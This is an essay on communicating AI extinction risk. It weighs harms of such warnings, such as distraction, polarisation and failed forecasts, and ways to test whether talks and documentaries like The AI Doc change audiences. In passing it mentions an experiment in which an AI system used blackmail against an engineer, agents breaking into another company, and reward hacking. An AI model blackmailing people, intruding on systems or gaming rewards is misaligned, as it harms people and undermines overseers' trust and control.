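Even an accurate message about extinction can do harm. It might draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing, advertise the companies it criticises, frighten people needlessly, or turn AI safety into one party's cause. If it predicts a date and nothing happens by then, people may not listen next time. The evidence for some of these harms is much stronger than for others.

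### Distraction

In June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A committee of the British House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee did not rule out catastrophe. The worry is that attention is limited, so readers, editors and senators who spend time on extinction have less time for biased software or deepfake pornography.

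In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

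The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The relevant test of whether they distract people from AI's present harms is their effect on ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
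| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, a rise, is clearly more than chance once the analysis corrects for the large number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the table's only sign of distraction, came very close to meeting that standard. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. The published p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that experiment, so any fall among its participants was probably small. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

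The experiments measured people's views straight after they had read five headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have time for only a few bills. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to news agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

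Researchers could test whether extinction warnings crowd out other AI issues by counting news articles and legislative hearings on each issue before and after a burst of extinction coverage, such as the one in September 2026. They would still have to guess what editors and legislators would have done without that coverage. So far, I see no obvious sign of crowding out. California regulated chatbots in 2025, the first state to do so according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), and data centres became a major issue in the midterms. Extinction warnings may even have helped by making AI of any kind more newsworthy. But biased software has not gained similar prominence, and a researcher who studies it could fairly say that the attention went elsewhere.

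In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. His title refers to the idea that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who wants people to stop discussing extinction, but legislatures still have limited time to deal with both kinds of risk.

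### Whether warnings advertise the product

In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They said responsibility lies with the people who build these systems. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American* later that year, and a version of it has since appeared on television in *Ghost in the Machine*.

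On this view, talk of extinction helps the companies. A chief executive who says his product might end the world is also saying that it is enormously powerful, which appeals to investors. Blaming a future machine makes the company look less responsible for what it does now. And if the danger is too technical for outsiders, governments will turn to the company for advice on regulation.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who call extinction talk a distraction would have to show that it increased investment, and that the investment then drew attention from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. The paper does accept that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

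The events of September 2026 also fit the advertising theory badly. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reports that growing alarm sent share prices down after Dario Amodei called for slower development. NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports that President Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Advertising would not normally make investors sell, though one day on the stock market proves little and a company that is ahead might prefer slower development.

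Many of the people who warn about AI have no stake in the companies. MIRI and ControlAI want to ban what the companies are trying to build, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. They may have other interests, such as donations or reputation, but a claim can serve someone's interest and still be true. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, for example, and fire is still a real danger. A speaker's interest is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else.

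The critics' case is strongest when a warning does the company no harm. A company risks little by saying "our future models could be dangerous", but admitting that "our agents broke into another company" invites lawsuits and investigations. When quoting an executive, a communicator can check whether the executive is admitting something embarrassing or asking for a rule that would cost the company money.

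### Anxiety and fatalism

A frightening message may distress people without making anyone safer, or convince them that nothing they do matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was his job, so people can feel fatalistic about AI without hearing about extinction.

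Evidence on distress about AI is thin. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they felt anxious about the rise of AI (*AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, 2026), but someone can agree without being seriously distressed. In the same poll, 72 per cent agreed that AI threatens human connection, so much of the unease may have nothing to do with human survival. Wang and Wang's questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure AI anxiety, covers learning to use AI and losing a job to it, among other things, so a high score doesn't show that someone fears extinction.

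Researchers have studied climate anxiety much more than anxiety about AI. The comparison is imperfect, because people can already see some effects of climate change and scientists agree far more about its cause. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey.

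It is unclear whether such feelings lead people to act. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) found that people with stronger negative emotions about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of 32 countries. They also did more for the environment in 24 of the countries, but were more likely to be activists in only 12. These are correlations, which could partly reflect a general tendency to worry. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised test of 11 short interventions in 63 countries. Gloomy information about the climate increased sharing of a message on social media the most, but none of the interventions got people to put more work into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If AI is similar, a terrifying video could be widely shared without getting people to act.

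People arguably have a right to know about a serious danger even if it upsets them. We don't usually think a doctor should hide a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. But a doctor also says what can be done, and fear-appeal research suggests that communicators should too. Among 284 American students, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found a weaker link between climate anxiety and symptoms of depression in those who took part in collective action, though perhaps students who are less depressed find it easier to organise.

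A speaker does not have to sound more hopeful than they are. Even someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky says that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superintelligence, which leaves people something to prevent. Tristan Harris's remark about friends who don't expect their children to reach high school includes no such condition. A 14-year-old who hears it can only worry, so a speaker visiting a school should leave it out or explain what could change the outcome.

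### Party differences

Climate change is also the standard cautionary example of polarisation. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked why Republicans had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and concluded that Republicans were largely reacting against what they heard Democratic politicians say. People who don't follow an issue closely often choose their position based on who is on each side.

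Americans' views on the risk of human extinction from AI now differ by party. In the ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats, 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to be chance, because even if only 350 people from each party had answered, its margin of error would be about 7 points.

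Other polls show a smaller gap or none. In August 2023, YouGov found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In Politico's poll of September 2026, according to The Blaze, 17 per cent of voters on both the left and the right called the risk that AI could destroy humanity almost certain, while 43 per cent on the left and 34 per cent on the right called it either significant or almost certain. A gap has probably opened since 2023, but the questions differ too much to tell when or how fast. YouGov also found a nine-point gap when it asked, without naming AI, about "a technology" ending the human race, so part of the difference may not be about AI.

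Pew has asked the same question about AI in daily life every year, so its results are much better evidence of a trend, though the question doesn't cover extinction. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), show the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
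| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, three months before the president began posting about AI hoaxes, so his posts did not start the reversal.

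Trump's posts may well have added to the polarisation. On 14 September, in one of six posts on the subject, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He likened the fears to the "Global Warming Scam" and, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*, accused Democrats of promoting them. He also mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the debate had become starkly personal. Republicans who had never thought about AI extinction now knew where the president stood. The party gap was nine points in Politico's poll, which ended the day after these posts, and 16 points in ABC's a month later. The posts could explain the larger gap, but so could the differences between the polls' questions.

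Republicans do not fully support Trump's approach to AI. The Pulse of NH reports that 54 per cent of them think the federal government is doing too little to regulate it. Half of Republicans who don't identify with his MAGA movement disapprove of how he is handling the issue. Among Americans overall, 49 per cent trust neither party to deal with it.

The two sides differ more over what to give up. In Politico's poll, 58 per cent of voters on the left and 44 per cent on the right wanted a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular want to keep a lead over other countries. More evidence about extinction won't address that concern, but a proposal that also binds China might. Engagious reports that in the dial tests, most of the conservative men who feared China would not restrain itself supported a binding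 international agreement. There were only a handful of these men, so campaigners should test this properly before relying on it.

The choice of messenger probably adds somewhat to polarisation. When Senator Sanders is the best-known supporter of a ban on superintelligence, the climate research suggests that many Republicans will reject the ban because of him. AI executives' warnings also failed to convince conservatives in the dial tests, though perhaps for other reasons, since Musk was one of the executives. Campaigners don't decide whom the news quotes, and a president who has made data centres central to his economic plans has his own reasons for dismissing the danger. But campaigners can at least avoid adding to the polarisation by finding speakers Republicans already trust, such as a retired general or a local sheriff, and by asking Republican legislators to co-sponsor a bill before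 it is announced.

### Forecasts that fail

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

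Critics still bring this up when Hinton warns about extinction. The two claims rest on different evidence, but listeners can check only the first, so they use it to decide whether to believe him. His correction was reasonable, but it reached far fewer people than the original remark, and it sounds like what anyone would say after a failed prediction. Politicians use old forecasts in the same way. When Trump dismissed the AI warnings again on 21 September, he began with "The same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

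The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. In experiments, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow advice, and that giving a probability with the forecast improved trust and decisions. People hear tornado warnings often enough to learn how reliable they are. They can't do this with warnings of human extinction, so they may give too much weight to a few failed predictions on related subjects.

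Giving a probability also makes it easier to interpret a year without a catastrophe. Suppose one speaker says there is a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, and another says 2 per cent a year for five years. A listener initially thinks each speaker is as likely to be right as someone who says there is no risk. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the listener should cut the chance that the first speaker was right from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The chance that the second speaker was right falls only to about 47 per cent, because that forecast implied about a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe. However, the second forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, so the speaker gets little credit for it, and it sounds much less urgent.

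Communicators could avoid the problem by never giving dates, but that would create others. A legislator needs to know whether to act this year or in 20 years. A speaker who won't give a date looks evasive, and less careful people will give one instead. False reassurance can also destroy trust, as it did among the Cumbrian sheep farmers, and so can silence. If researchers privately expected AI to do serious damage, said nothing, and turned out to be right, the public would have good reason not to listen to them again.

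On balance, it is better to give a date with a probability and to say in advance what would change the forecast. A researcher might say, "I think there's an even chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2032. If agents still need human help partway through long tasks in 2028, I'll push the date back." Anyone who revises such a forecast should publish the new one beside the old, with the reason for the change.

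## Measuring whether it worked

Communicators who claim that a talk or film worked should be as willing to check that claim as forecasters are to check their predictions. The right test depends on whether the aim was to change the audience's understanding, beliefs, concern or actions. Views, ticket sales and viewer-minutes don't measure any of these.

| Aim | A measure that fits | An easy substitute that doesn't |
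|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain why developers might lose control of an AI system, and give the best reply | "Did you learn something?" |
| Belief | How likely is AI to cause human extinction this century? | "Was the film convincing?" |
| Concern | Rank AI among the country's problems | "Are you more concerned now?" |
| Action | Signatures on a real petition | "Would you sign a petition?" |

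The substitutes make it easy for respondents to please whoever is asking. Wilson got his figure of 79 per cent from a question like the third. The first Engagious dial tests also showed that support for regulation does not mean people believe the extinction argument.

Measures of knowledge and concern can also move in opposite directions. Society for Risk Analysis' *Efforts to Boost Climate Change Concern May Have Opposite Effect* (2008) publicised a survey in which better-informed Americans were less concerned about global warming. The survey couldn't show that information had reduced their concern, because confident people may both feel well informed and worry less. But an evaluator who measured only concern and treated it as a sign of knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the more concerned people were better informed.

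### The Harvard event

The best-documented test of a talk on AI and extinction took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people heard Nate Soares summarise his book for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 129 people filled in an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. The analysis covers the 89 who did both.

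Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The median moved up by only one of the seven ranges people could choose from, but this appears as a much larger rise, from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who put the risk at 40 per cent or more rose from 57 to 65 per cent.

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
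|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect of people hearing an argument for the first time. All the groups started with similar estimates, so having less room to rise doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't go up. The fall among experts comes from only two people, and if each had been equally likely to go up or down, both would have gone down one time in four. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have felt they had known little before.

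Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 29 to 6 would occur less than once in 8,000 tries. It is harder to know what caused the rise and whom it applies to.

The event had no control group. Any change in people's answers was probably still due to the event, since little else could have reached the audience in an hour. But it is harder to tell whether Soares's arguments caused the change, because an hour spent thinking about a frightening subject might have had some of the same effect, whatever he said. To test this, a second audience could have heard an equally good speaker argue that the risk is small.

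Social pressure probably made the rise look larger than it was. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour know which answer he wants.

Self-selection limits the result to people who would come to a talk with this title, and to about half of those who came. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk didn't impress them, the average for those who stayed is too high.

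Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. This doesn't change how many people moved up or down, but it may have influenced how the paper interprets those shifts. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, which the paper takes as a sign of greater clarity. However, a skilled speaker can also make people more confident of something false. Nobody surveyed the audience again, so the change may have been brief.

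The event is therefore good evidence that an hour with a persuasive speaker can raise the estimates that interested newcomers give on the spot. It doesn't show whether they understood the argument, because the survey measured only their probability estimates, their confidence in those estimates, and whether they thought reducing the risk should be a global priority. These answers can't distinguish people who followed every step from people who simply trusted Soares. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have benefited most from Kestin's objections, but they would count as failures if the goal was to raise estimates.

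### Tests of AI risk videos and articles

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested short videos and news articles in the same way. *Paper summary*, a LessWrong post about a study by the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis, describes ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. After people watched or read one item, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it more than articles did.

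The study also used the open question from the Observatory's awareness series, and counted a success whenever someone named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. By this measure, 40 per cent of people became more aware. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will find it easy to name AI, so the question partly tests short-term memory. The scoring also counted a fall in AI's ranking as "no effect", so people who reordered their lists at random would have produced some successes with no failures to offset them.

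In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average increase in concern ranged from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for items from CNN and *The Economist*. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, which may be true, but the items also differed in content. Only 50 people saw each item, so *The Economist*'s lead over CNN on awareness, 52 per cent to 48, was a difference of two people.

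Neither study had a control group or a follow-up, and the Observatory itself called for longer studies and tests of documentaries. Nobody seems to have published an audience study of *The AI Doc*.

One reader of the first study objected to measuring success by how many people "now have a new nightmare". A test could address this objection by checking whether the newly worried people had learned anything.

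### *The Day After*

Researchers have studied some earlier films about catastrophe more carefully, and the studies support only part of Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that some films have "proven successful" in making an issue more salient and mobilising the public. Their examples include the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and *The Day After*, ABC's television drama about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. More than 80 million Americans watched the drama on 20 November 1983.

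Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, used random national telephone surveys conducted before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They also looked at messages to Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or weapons, or start a new movement. The one surprise was a change in favour of President Reagan, whose arms policy many people had expected the film to damage. It may have helped that his secretary of state defended the policy on ABC straight after the film.

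Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial effects. Nuclear war became more salient, and people felt less able to do anything about it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Steyaert (1985) had predicted the opposite, reasoning that the film frightened viewers without showing them a clear way to remove the threat.

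The two main studies don't necessarily conflict. Crossen and colleagues focused on people's policy opinions and actions, while Schofield and Pavelchak measured feelings and intentions. A film can make people think more about nuclear war without changing which policy they support, and many people who intend to join a campaign never do.

Many of the effects that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. They attribute this to the enormous controversy around it. If they're right, people who don't watch a famous film are a poor control group for those who do. Other news could also have been responsible, since American nuclear missiles were arriving in western Europe that month. Longer trends matter too. Powell points out in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the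 film came out.

The film's most important effect may have been on Reagan, an effect that no survey of ordinary viewers would have detected. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed" and determined that there should never be a nuclear war. He didn't change his policy straight away, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed to his later arms talks with the Soviet Union.

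### *An Inconvenient Truth* and later documentaries

Al Gore's climate documentary reached American cinemas in 2006. *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) reports one study of cinema-goers and one of students. Watching the film increased all three, but a month later the students' willingness had not necessarily led to action.

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011), which used sales records instead of a survey. It compared sales of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions, in postal areas within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with sales in areas further away. National climate news would have affected both groups. If sales rose more near the cinemas while the film was showing, and the two groups had otherwise followed the same trend,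 the film is the most likely reason.

In June and July 2006, offset sales near the cinemas were about 50 per cent higher than they would have been without the film. There was weaker evidence of a smaller effect in the next two months, and by October the effect was close to zero. The offsets typically covered one year, so satisfied buyers would have renewed them in the summer of 2007, but sales near the cinemas didn't rise again. The seller sent no specific renewal reminder, and some buyers may have forgotten.

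The 50 per cent increase also comes from a small number of sales. The seller, Carbonfund, sold 544 offsets near the cinemas in those two months, and Jacobsen attributes 182 of them, worth $16,150, to the film. If other sellers had the same increase, he estimates that the film produced about 7,280 extra purchases nationally. The film took about $20 million at the box office over the same period.

He also mentions that the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 to 50 per cent between June and July 2006. The film may have caused some of this rise, but the poll covered the whole country, so there is no comparison group.

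Effects faded after other climate films too. Howell surveyed people before they saw the British film *The Age of Stupid*, straight afterwards, and again 10 to 14 weeks later. Their concern, motivation and sense that they could do something had all risen by the second survey, but the rise had disappeared by the third. The first two surveys alone would not have shown this decline. The viewers were also unlike the general public, as people who choose to watch a climate documentary usually are.

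A film can have lasting effects if it changes what an organisation does. The Conversation's *The truth about inconvenient truths* cites *Blackfish*, the 2013 documentary about captive orcas, as a rare success. SeaWorld announced in 2016 that it would stop breeding orcas, and that decision didn't depend on viewers staying angry. An AI documentary could similarly influence a law or a company's policy, but its influence would be very hard to separate from that of everything else in the news.

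### A better test of a documentary

Researchers could recruit people for a study of documentaries, without mentioning AI, and randomly assign them to watch *The AI Doc* or a film of similar length and quality on another subject. The comparison film is needed because two hours of any serious documentary might leave people gloomier or more eager to please the researchers. The analysis should include everyone assigned to each film, even those who switched it off. Otherwise, if people who disagreed with the film stopped watching, it would seem more persuasive than it was.

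This would show how the film affects people who are paid to watch it, who may react differently from those who choose to. To study people who choose to watch, a distributor could offer early access to a random half of those who ask for it and survey both halves before the general release.

The questionnaire needs to measure what viewers know as well as how worried they are. One question could test for a misunderstanding that reviewers of *The AI Doc* seem to have picked up: "In the experiment where an AI system used blackmail, was the engineer it threatened a real person?" Another could ask viewers to explain how AI might come to do most AI research, and why that might or might not speed up progress.

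At least one question should ask for the best reason to think that AI will *not* cause human extinction. Two people could mark the answers without knowing which film anyone had seen, giving 0 for no reason, 1 for a relevant claim and 2 for a claim with an explanation. Ideally, one marker would be worried about extinction and the other sceptical. If viewers of *The AI Doc* were more worried than the other group but scored no better on this question, the film would have persuaded them without teaching them much about the disagreement.

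To measure whether people act, researchers could offer every participant a real petition to sign, or the chance to give part of their payment to charity. They should state in advance which result matters most. With ten unrelated questions and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a film with no effect would still have a 40 per cent chance of showing at least one "significant" result.

The second survey should come some weeks later. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* describes an experiment on immigration policy that included a three-minute video and measured people's views immediately and again after five weeks. Howell's interval of 10 to 14 weeks would be a harder test. The later survey should cover several subjects, so that people are less likely to remember what the researchers want to hear. The researchers should also ask people in the other group whether they have since seen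 *The AI Doc*.

### How many people it takes

Suppose half of the comparison group can answer a question correctly and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55 per cent among people who saw the film. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference that is really there (called 80 per cent *power*). The number of people needed in each group is roughly

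2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when people are evenly split. The 2 is there because both groups vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 0.05 at the end is the difference the researchers hope to detect.

| Difference to detect, starting from 50% | People needed in each group |
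|---|---|
| 2.5 points | about 6,280 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 100 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If a quarter of the participants don't return for the follow-up, the researchers need to start with about 2,090 in each group to end up with 1,570. Without that allowance, paying 3,140 people $12 an hour to watch a 104-minute film would cost about $65,000, not counting fees or the time spent answering questions.

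Jacobsen's method would avoid these payments, since someone could compare letters to Congress from areas near the cinemas that showed *The AI Doc* with letters from areas farther away. But so few people saw the film in cinemas that any effect would probably be too small to detect.

### What a small project can do

A creator with a few hundred dollars can't detect a five-point change, and shouldn't claim to have found one from 50 viewers. But a small study can detect large effects, and a video may well change what viewers know about one specific point more than it changes how worried they are. If 50 per cent of people who had watched a five-minute video about reward hacking could explain it, compared with 30 per cent of the comparison group, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing a short clip also costs much less than testing a whole film.

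Asking the same question before and after also helps, provided there is still a comparison group. Much of the variation in people's answers comes from what they already thought, and researchers can adjust for that. If answers on a numerical scale correlate at 0.64 between the two surveys, as they did in the Annenberg surveys, the study needs about 40 per cent fewer people. The first survey may alert people to the subject, so it is best to run it a week or so earlier, with other questions mixed in.

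A college or church can get a control group with little extra work. If 60 people want to see a film, the organiser can hold two screenings a week apart and draw lots for who goes first. Everyone answers the questions between the two screenings, when only half have seen the film. With 30 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 36 percentage points. If ten colleges ran this test with the same questions and pooled their results, they could detect a difference of about 11 points.

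Someone who can't arrange even this can still ask ten viewers to explain the film in their own words. Their answers can reveal misunderstandings, though ten people are too few to show how common each one is.
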